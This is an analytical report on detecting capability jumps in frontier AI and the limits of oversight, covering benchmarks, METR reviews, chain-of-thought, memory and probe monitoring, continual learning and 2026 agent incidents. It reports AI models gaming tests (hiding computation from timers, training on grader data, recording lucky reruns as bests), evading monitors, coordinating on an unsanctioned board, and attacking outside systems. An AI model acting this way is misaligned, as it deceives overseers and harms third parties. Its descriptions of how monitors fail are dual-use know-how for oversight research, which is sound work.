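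| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 | 0.6 |

On the training-speed test, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by as much as Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6. On the other four tests, Opus 4.6 hardly improved on Opus 4.5 or did slightly worse, and Mythos Preview then did clearly better. The results would therefore suggest no jump to a reader who saw only the training-speed test, but a dramatic one to a reader who saw only the robot test.

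Scores can also rise because a model cheats. In the training-speed test, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function outside the timed section. In the forecasting test, it found the grader's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts and had people check the best remaining ones. In ordinary use, the model ran about 160 extra experiments on a piece of code, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such result, 7.473 microseconds, as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. Chance can raise the score in the same way on any test that keeps the best of many attempts.

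METR's time horizons don't settle how large the step was. METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. If horizons double every four months, 12 hours becomes about 14 after one month and 17 after two, so "at least 16 hours" could mean that Mythos Preview was on trend or far above it.

Anthropic's broadest evidence is its own version of the Epoch index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to the scores of its leading models up to a turning point and another to the later scores. The second line rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic chose as the turning point. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview appears to be above the earlier trend, but with large error bars. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about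 AI progress, replied that the index was close to trend.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because they describe different trends. Anthropic looked only at its own models, whereas Epoch's frontier includes every developer's. A company that falls slightly behind and then catches up will show a jump in its own trend but little or none in the industry's. An index also averages over many skills, so a model could improve sharply at hacking while its overall score stayed close to the trend.

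In a more direct outside test, Anthropic's partners gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution rests on five key insights. Opus 4.6 found two of them and Mythos Preview found four. The partners estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those insights, implement them and test them. But they noted that the problem was unusually well suited to AI, since the model could quickly check whether an idea worked.

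Anthropic noticed the gain before release, whatever its exact size. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. Testing then revealed the hacking ability, and Anthropic restricted access. This counts against the premise that overseers would fail to notice a large gain. It is a favourable case, though, because the gain came with a new set of weights, and developers look hardest at new models.

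Staff were already using the model when Anthropic released it to partners, and some models never get a public release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* describes a system that Anthropic uses heavily for coding and other internal work but doesn't plan to release. Anthropic reviews such models before internal use, but the review is much shorter, and thezvi notes that most of its evidence comes from older checkpoints.

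### Telling an acceleration from noise

A single model above trend might be a one-off or the start of faster progress, and overseers want to know which as early as possible. Ho and colleagues tested how soon benchmark scores could reveal a change, using simulated data in which they knew when progress sped up. Capability rose steadily until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Software given only the scores estimated each model's capability, fitted two lines to the estimates for the best models, and raised an alarm if the second line was sufficiently steeper.

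With a moderate amount of noise, the software detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations only slightly sooner, if at all. Noise affected detection time far more. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half to four times the baseline level, detection took about four times as long on average.

The software also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period it examined. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the software always detects it if so. At the average false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

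0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23 per cent

More than three in four alarms would be false. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

They then applied the method to real scores and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold threshold, so the software would not have raised an alarm. The change seems real, because the growth of METR's horizons sped up by a similar amount in 2024. So a fixed threshold can miss a real acceleration as well as report false ones.

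A single company has much less data. Ho's simulations contained about 60 models a year, while Anthropic's trend line uses only the few models that set a new company record. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 10 points a year, and two months after its last record it measures a gain of 4 points. That is a rate of 24 points a year, 2.4 times the usual one. If the measured gain could be off by 2 points either way, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.6. Comparing slopes also can't yet distinguish a single step up from a lasting increase in pace, since both make the most recent line steeper.

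Later models help to distinguish a step from a sustained acceleration. In the August report, according to thezvi, Anthropic put the Opus models on its extrapolated trend and Mythos several months ahead of it. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on the company's index, which thezvi reads as about a month's progress, though the figure may understate the abilities of a model built for internal work. So far this looks more like a step, but it would take several more models to be confident.

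Benchmark scores also can't show why progress sped up. This matters to Anthropic because its policy sets a threshold at AI systems producing two years of progress in one, and its range of 1.86 to 4.3 includes values on both sides of that threshold. Anthropic argues that AI was not the cause. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances, who credited human research, but it can't publish the details. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic estimates that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because testing promising ideas takes a lot of computing power, and that a doubling would need roughly ten times the benefit staff reported. It also followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought. The point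 about computing power is persuasive, but outsiders have to take the interviews largely on trust.

### Tests that run out of room

In Ho's method, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark of difficulty D is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α depends on how varied the questions are. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73. A model that is already 4 units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2 per cent, and the same gain of one unit raises that to 99.3. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone moves a score near 98 per cent by more than a point. The gain in capability is the same in both cases, but on the easy benchmark nobody could tell it from luck.

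Combining benchmarks helps only if some of them are hard enough. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is one reason for the wide error bars. But Ho and colleagues point out that the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new, harder benchmarks, because few models have done well on them.

Anthropic's research tests had been saturating for some time. The February report says that Opus 4.6 was at or near the ceiling on most tasks in one suite. On the internal research suite in the table above, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that a model was equal to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 in February, which Anthropic later updated to 0.612. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604, so the suite could no longer rule this out for the newest models even before the February report. By August, in a passage that Axios quotes,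 Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" and that it was less confident in its assessment than before. It had rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the August rating as "low", with noticeably less conviction.

METR has the same difficulty. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. The figure for Mythos Preview is at that limit. Later models with horizons of 30 and 100 hours could both score "more than 16", even though the second horizon is nearly two doublings longer.

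Harder tests can restore some room for scores to rise. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report introduced CoBench, which asks a model to diagnose the causes of problems that the company has already solved in its own work. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and Model 2 scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85. CoBench therefore shows a clear difference between models that the company's index puts only 1.5 points apart. The gap between Model 2 and Mythos Preview probably looks larger than it is, because Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably. A future model could still improve a lot before reaching the ceiling.

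### Asking the staff

As models approached the maximum scores on its tests, Anthropic relied more on people's judgement. For the February report, it asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on the surrounding software could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought so, and this became its main evidence that the risk was very low.

The main outside check on this argument is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Staff who put the chance at 1 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as those who put it at 45 per cent, a difference that matters greatly when the risk is catastrophic.

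Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because software developers had judged this poorly in its experiments.

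METR's objection to the argument itself is more serious. Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace researchers completely, but progress might speed up dramatically if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction. A test for full automation would come back negative the whole time. METR recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

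METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had found limits, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release. METR began its review on 6 March and gave Anthropic its final versions on 27 April. By then, Mythos Preview had replaced Opus 4.6 as the company's strongest model, and METR states that its review doesn't apply to the newer model.

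Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have been lower if it had clarified the question. Even so, several people who worked with the model every day thought it could become much more useful without any change to its weights.

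### When the tested system has less to work with

Poor elicitation is the most likely reason these tests would miss a gain that occurs with fixed weights. If a test gives the model a shorter or poorer context than it has in actual use, it can miss such a gain even if the tasks are hard and the testers run them every week.

Anthropic found that a bug in its testing software had limited every model to a context of 200,000 tokens, including models that can read a million. It reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6, and the new scores didn't change its earlier conclusions. But if a model gets much better when it can read a long history, the bug could have hidden most of the improvement. The results would have looked like those of a slightly weaker model, so they wouldn't have revealed the error.

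Time limits can have a similar effect. In the outside test with five insights, the partners could run only a limited number of experiments, so Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound on what Mythos Preview can do. The harness matters at least as much, as the near-tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often come from prompts, software and amounts of computation that differ from those in real products. An index built from such scores can therefore stay on trend while the products people use improve faster.

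Better elicitation won't fix every weakness. Anthropic lists cases in which Mythos Preview confidently stated invented facts or failed to check its work, and doesn't expect better prompting to resolve these problems in general. A model could also deliberately underperform, and a richer context might not correct for that.

Testers can estimate how much they are missing by repeating a test with different amounts of context. Suppose an agent completes 40 per cent of its tasks with 50,000 tokens of relevant material, 46 per cent with 100,000 and 52 per cent with 200,000. The score rises by 6 points with each doubling and shows no sign of levelling off. If users can supply a million tokens and the pattern continues, they will see about 66 per cent, so the testers shouldn't report 52 per cent as the system's capability. The pattern may not continue, because small models often get worse with very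 long contexts. To find out, the testers would need to run the test with the full million tokens.

The content of the context matters as well as its length. An agent with an empty notes file is a poor substitute for one that has worked at the same company for three months. Testers could ask customers for permission to copy their agents' notes, or let an agent build up its own for several weeks before the evaluation. Neither method would cover everything a system might learn after release, but both would give testers an idea of how fast its performance improves with experience.

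Developers could then include that improvement when they decide how often to test. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart. If better notes and tools can also double a given model's horizon, the system in use by the end of those six months could have a horizon more than five times the last one measured.

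## Whether monitoring during use would show a gain

A gain that an agent makes after release won't appear when testers repeat the pre-release tests on the released model. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, explain why with a simple formula. A system that receives an input x draws its output from the distribution

p(output | z, x)

where z is the system's state, meaning everything it has retained, including the conversation so far, its stored notes and its weights. Testers who load the released model start from its original state, so their results may say little about an agent whose state has since changed.

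Many products already keep notes between conversations, and researchers are developing systems that update their own weights during use. Overseers of such systems need evidence from actual use.

### Evidence from actions

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broad study of such evidence by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. The study found that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. Overseers can examine what a system does, the reasoning it writes, its messages to other agents and its internal activations. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but developers don't routinely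 track many of the properties these techniques depend on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates each for likelihood and severity. Taylor explains that "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. Severity runs from low to extremely high, where a problem would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. These ratings are judgements, but they show how moderate risks add up. If five problems each had a 55 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 98 per cent. In practice they would not be independent, because one change in a model's design could make both its reasoning and its memory harder to read.

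The most basic evidence of a gain is the agent's actions, and a short log of them makes a large gain easy to detect if the task has a clear outcome. Suppose an agent's notes raise its completion rate on a recurring 20-step task from 1 to 36 per cent. An overseer could set an alarm for any batch of 20 tasks in which the agent completes at least three. The alarm would go off in about one batch in 1,000 at the old rate and in 99 per cent of batches at the new one.

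Smaller gains take much longer to detect. The overseer would need about 1,600 tasks before the change and another 1,600 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion rate from 50 to 55 per cent at the usual level of statistical significance. Users can also hide a gain unintentionally by giving the agent harder work as it improves, in which case its completion rate may stay at 60 per cent for months. Overseers can avoid this by periodically testing the agent on a fixed set of reference tasks, preferably using a temporary copy so that the original doesn't learn from the test.

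Action monitoring is less effective when the use of a dangerous skill looks like ordinary work. An agent that has learned to find software flaws may take the same kinds of actions as one that checks code for errors. Taylor and colleagues consider action monitoring a minimum level of oversight, useful mainly when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. The experts disagreed about whether it would be enough to prevent harm when combined with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious actions.

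### Readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning could reveal a gain before the agent uses it, for example if the agent writes that a method from last week's notes would also work on a different system. Taylor and colleagues consider written reasoning the most informative signal monitors currently have.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. Models need to write out their reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks, because they can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass, and they often write it out even when they don't need to. The second reason is less dependable, because training could change this habit without making the model less capable.

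The first reason also weakens as models improve. If a new model can do in one forward pass what its predecessor had to do in several written steps, it may no longer write those steps down. Monitors would then have less to read just as the model became more capable. This is one reason Taylor and colleagues want developers to measure how much a model can do in a single pass.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. A model that can avoid a monitor may not usually do so, but the ability makes finding nothing unusual in its reasoning weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

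A new design called latent reasoning, in which a model passes its internal activations back to itself instead of writing text, could remove the readable record more completely. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends measuring "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest chain of computation a system can carry out without writing anything a person could read. As a simplified example, a model with 100 layers that writes a word after every pass has a depth of about 100. If it can run 1,000 passes on its own activations before writing a word, its depth is about 100,000.

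Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants outside reviewers to check developers' evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly whenever a new design greatly increases this depth. The reviews would cover internal prototypes as well as released models. They would show whether a monitor could still follow the reasoning, which is useful to know before relying on that monitor to find a gain, but they would not measure what any particular agent had learned since the last review.

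Developers could also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If they penalise the model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. For example, a developer could train on the model's actions and use its reasoning only as an independent check.

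### Text memory and vector memory

Stored notes are the most direct evidence of what an agent has learned from its work. If the notes are text, an overseer can compare this week's file with last week's and search it for new methods. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a filter can also inspect what the agent retained. This helps against an attacker who supplies dangerous material in small, harmless-looking pieces, because the agent's notes may bring the pieces together.

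Overseers may have a lot of notes to read. An agent that writes 2,000 words of notes a day has 180,000 words after 90 days, and 10,000 such agents have 1.8 billion. Overseers would have to use other models to read most of them. The notes may also be in a private shorthand, as Astra's were when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games. Finding a useful method in the notes doesn't prove that the agent can carry it out, since models sometimes fail to use good notes of their own.

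A future system might instead use vector memory, which stores activations. A text memory might contain the sentence "The export fails if the date is missing." A vector memory would contain numbers that the model had computed while working on the export, and the model could load them directly when a similar problem arose. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* predicts that developers will add long-term memory in some form because it is useful, and describes both designs as possibilities. Overseers could not read the numbers as they would read text, though the numbers may still be partly interpretable, especially if they correspond to a known passage.

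As with notes, overseers could still measure the memory's effect by testing the agent with and without it, even if nobody can interpret the numbers in the store. But they would have to choose the right tasks without readable notes, which might have revealed a skill they hadn't thought to test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep memory in text where possible and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident.

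### Internal activations

If reasoning and memory became unreadable, overseers would need to rely more on methods that examine activations. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes

score = w·a + b

where a is a list of activations, and researchers choose the numbers w and b so that the score is high when a certain concept is present. They do this with labelled examples, such as passages about cyberattacks and passages about other subjects. Taylor and colleagues say that developers are starting to use simple probes in some products, while the more advanced methods are still too immature for broad use in safety-critical work.

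A probe for a concept is a poor measure of competence. A probe for cyberattacks might give the same score to an agent planning a hopeless attack and one planning a good attack. If an agent's notes enabled it to plan the good attack instead of the hopeless one, the probe could fail to show the gain. A probe for the internal steps of a successful method would be more useful, but researchers would first have to identify those steps, as they did for induction heads.

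Probes have an advantage while the weights stay fixed, because the activations keep representing concepts in the same way. If the system updates its weights after release, the representation of a concept may drift, and the old values of w and b may stop working. The overseers might then see the score fall even though the agent was thinking about cyberattacks more often.

Asking the agent takes less effort than any of these methods, and developers are trying to train models to report their own misconduct. But Taylor notes that problems are usually much harder to find when a model isn't aware of them. An agent may not know that it has improved, since it often has no record of how well it did the same work three months ago.

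### Safety training no longer comes last

Developers normally train a model to be capable, then train it to behave safely, test it and release it with fixed weights. Safety training is therefore one of the last things to change the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning removes it. Learning during use is in effect another phase of training, in which a system gets better at whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

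In-context learning can change a model's behaviour without adding a capability. For example, if it weakens the model's refusals, users may see the model write a computer virus that it was already able to write when it was released.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how a new capability could arise from harmless use. A coding assistant that helps a security researcher might become skilled at attack methods as a side effect of getting better at its legitimate work. They also warn that practice in one field could improve performance in a seemingly unrelated one. So far, their evidence for this comes from ordinary training, where adding code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in natural language.

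A developer might try to limit such changes by keeping the weights within some distance of the version it tested. If a system makes 30 daily updates of equal size in random directions, it will typically end up about 5.5 update-lengths from where it started (√30 ≈ 5.5). If all the updates point the same way, it will end up 30 lengths away. An agent that does the same kind of work every day may be closer to the second case. Even a strict limit on distance would not guarantee that the model's capabilities stay close to those tested, because a small change to the weights can sometimes greatly change what a model does.

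Developers could repeat safety training so that it is again the last training a model receives. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a protocol in which developers would give a model a small amount of training in its intended character every day before putting it back into use. This might preserve the model's refusals and honesty, but it wouldn't remove a new skill, so developers would still need to measure what the model could now do.

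According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release systems with unlimited, unreadable updates. They might instead let such a system learn internally and release fixed snapshots as often as they can test them. This seems sensible for customers, but the system with the largest gains would then be inside the company, where outsiders would have the least evidence. The post also predicts that developers of open models will eventually release systems that learn without limit, which could pressure other companies to follow.

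### Testing a trajectory instead of a snapshot

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that testers evaluate the path a learning system takes, which they call its trajectory, as well as the system at release. At each point, testers would measure the system's capabilities and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A higher success rate on hacking tasks would be a change in capability, and a lower refusal rate would be a change in propensity.

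Testers would first run the system in a sandbox, a controlled environment where it does simulated work over many sessions. Some inputs would follow a script, some would come from simulated users who react to the system, and some would depend on the system's own choices. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning, measure the system's capabilities and propensities, and then let it continue. They would run many copies through different histories in parallel, because one history can't show the range of possible results.

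The measurements would provide estimates of how often normal use leads to an undesirable result and how easily an attacker could cause one. They would also supply data for a predictive monitor, which is software that uses a system's current state and upcoming inputs to estimate, for example, the chance that a capability will exceed some threshold after another 100 tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an existing predictive monitor for in-context learning, which uses a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour will change as evidence accumulates in its context.

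Such a forecast could warn overseers before the gain occurred, which none of the other methods can do reliably. It would also help with a weakness of existing monitors, which developers tune on the released model. A monitor tuned this way might learn which patterns of reasoning usually come before an attack, but if the agent later learns a different way to attack, the monitor may miss it for the same reason that the pre-release tests did.

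It makes more sense to schedule tests by tasks completed than by date, because systems work at different rates. With monthly tests, an agent that does five tasks a day would complete about 150 between tests, while one that does 500 a day would complete about 15,000. Testers could instead measure an agent after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. This spacing would suit improvement that gradually slows, as it does in many experiments with in-context examples. But testers would not see an abrupt gain between 1,000 and 10,000 tasks until the last test, so they would also need quick checks in between.

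The cost depends mainly on the number of histories. Suppose testers run 40 copies through 1,000 tasks each and pause after every 100 to give each copy a 500-task test. The copies would do 240,000 tasks in total, 40,000 to gain experience and 200,000 as tests. Testing the released model once would take only 500. At one dollar per task, that is $240,000 instead of $500. A large developer could afford this before a major release, but could hardly afford it after every update to every customer's agent.

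Testing only a sample of the agents in use would take less work, but it could easily miss rare cases. If one in 100 agents had the gain, overseers would need to test about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 had it, they would need to test about 30,000. Action logs and notes could help overseers choose which agents to test, if the gain left a trace in them.

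Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two more basic obstacles. One is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an agent differ by δ₀ on some measure, and the difference after t sessions is

δ(t) = δ₀·e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. If the difference doubles every ten sessions, it grows a hundredfold in about 66. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 33 sessions. Nobody yet knows how common this kind of growth is in learning agents.

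The other obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several lasting patterns of behaviour. One copy of an agent might write an early note telling itself to ask before making a risky change, while another writes that approval wastes time. If each copy then rereads and follows its own note, the difference persists. If one run in 1,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, 40 sandbox runs have only about a 4 per cent chance of including such a run. Forty harmless runs would therefore be weak evidence that no dangerous pattern exists.

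Developers could make these problems easier by designing systems whose learning is predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make systems with different histories converge, limits on how much experience a system can accumulate, and automatic circuit-breakers that stop or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Nobody has shown that these measures preserve most of the benefit of continual learning. Testing them now on agents that already keep notes would be much easier than testing them later on systems that rewrite their own weights.

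### Regulating a model that keeps changing

A regulator can ask a developer to test a particular version of a model and report the results. If a system learns continually, someone must decide when it has become a new version. If any change counts, an agent could need a new assessment every time it saves a note. If only the developer's announced releases count, the agent could change for a year without being reassessed.

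Medical devices that learn pose a similar problem, and Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal to keep monitoring them after approval and give them standardised tests as they learn. Such monitoring and testing is easier for a device that reads one kind of scan, because its task and acceptable error rate stay the same. A general-purpose agent can acquire skills that were irrelevant to its approval, and two customers' agents can learn different things.

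Regulators could instead set rules for the learning process. They might require a developer to save a recoverable copy at fixed intervals, log what the system retained, and run reference tasks after the system had done a certain amount of work. A result above an agreed threshold would require a fuller assessment. No one would have to decide what counts as a new version, but the developer would have to know where copies of the system were running. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are voluntary, and that commercial pressure won't persuade every developer to adopt them.

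Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to submit quarterly summaries. A quarterly summary could reveal a gain that took a year, but it would usually come too late if the gain took only a week.

### How long discovery took in 2026

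Several incidents in 2026 show how long it can take to notice that AI agents have done something serious. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions. The incidents are evidence about monitoring, not about how fast the agents had improved, because they involved actions rather than measured gains in capability.

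| Incident | When it happened | When the responsible organisation learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 26 August (detailed reports) |
| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | By 25 September |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
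| Unsanctioned actions in UK AI Security Institute tests | July | 28 July | By 5 August |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had likely carried it out. The agents had been taking part in a cyber evaluation, where one might expect unusually close monitoring. It also mattered that the victim had its own security staff. An agent that became better at hacking without attacking anyone would give no outside organisation a reason to raise the alarm.

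METR investigated the incident and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. A board like this can serve as a shared memory, which a monitor that follows each agent separately could miss. METR's figures don't show how much the board improved the agents' performance. To measure that, researchers would have to compare agents that had access to the board with similar agents that didn't.

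OpenAI took much longer to learn of the Medicare access, between 44 and 74 days depending on when in August it found out. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' probing of US government sites, which puts the public disclosure about 14 weeks after the access. The delay before public disclosure matters to outside overseers because they can't respond to something that only the company knows.

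Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The disclosure therefore came three to four months after the first breach. The breaches went unnoticed for at most that long, because the period includes the time Anthropic spent investigating after it discovered them.

Overseers can contain an incident quickly. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute detected suspicious activity on 28 July and contained it within an hour. The institute's staff were running the tests themselves and could stop them. A team monitoring thousands of customers' agents would have more to search through and might need someone else's permission to act.

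These cases suggest that overseers can miss important changes for weeks, but they aren't a representative sample. Incidents that monitors stopped immediately may never have become public, and others may still be undiscovered. A breach leaves evidence on someone else's computers, while a gain in capability may leave none until the agent uses it. Overseers who took weeks to notice a breach probably wouldn't reliably notice an unused skill much sooner, unless they regularly tested for it.

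### Responding in time

The delay matters more when capability grows quickly. If an agent's capability doubled every four months, it would grow by about 5 per cent in the nine days that OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack, and by 29 to 53 per cent in the interval before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access. If capability doubled every week, it would grow about 2.4-fold in the nine days and between 78-fold and 1,500-fold in the longer interval. No experiment has shown an agent's capability doubling every week over such a period.

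Once overseers suspect a gain, they can re-test the system, clear or restrict its memory, return it to an earlier state, or pause it.

| Response | Gain over hours | Gain over weeks | Gain over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-test | Only a short automatic test is fast enough | A focused test is fast enough | A full evaluation is fast enough if overseers schedule it |
| Clear or restrict memory | Fast enough if automatic | Fast enough for gains stored in notes | Fast enough, but users lose more useful work |
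| Roll back | Fast enough if recent copies exist | Fast enough if overseers can find a safe copy | Possible, but the safe copy may be old |
| Pause | Fast enough if automatic or if staff are on call | Fast enough | Fast enough |

A re-test provides information but doesn't stop the system. A test of 500 five-minute tasks takes almost 42 hours if one copy of the system does them in sequence, or 25 minutes if 100 copies share them. Interpreting an unexpected result can take much longer. METR's review of one part of Anthropic's February risk report took more than seven weeks, which would be too slow for a system that was still learning.

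Clearing the memory removes a gain that depends on notes, if no other copies exist. Overseers should save the notes first, since they are the best evidence of what the agent learned. Overseers can also make the memory read-only or remove only the entries on one subject. Both options preserve more useful work than clearing the memory, but the second requires finding all the relevant entries, which is much harder with a vector memory. If the system has updated its weights, clearing the notes may leave most of the gain in place.

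A rollback can undo changes to both notes and weights, but it requires saved copies and some idea of when the gain occurred. With 90 daily copies, overseers could test the middle one, discard the half of the period in which the gain did not occur, and repeat. They would find the day the gain appeared in about seven tests, if it persisted after that. If agents share a memory, overseers would have to roll back every agent that used it, or the lesson could return from one that wasn't rolled back. Developers also can't roll back a model whose weights other people have downloaded.

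Pausing an agent gives overseers time for the other responses. An automatic monitor can do this almost immediately by withdrawing the agent's access to its tools, even before anyone understands what has changed. But false alarms disrupt customers' work. If a company runs 10,000 agents and the monitor wrongly pauses one in 1,000 each day, ten customers a day will lose a working agent. A less disruptive first step would be to stop the agent from learning while letting it continue with approved tasks.

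Any response beyond an automatic pause requires someone with the authority to act. Help Net Security reports that the person in one named role at an AI company can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but that no role is publicly identified as responsible for withdrawing it. The company may have assigned that job privately. If it hasn't, overseers who noticed a gain within hours could still take days to decide who should switch the system off.
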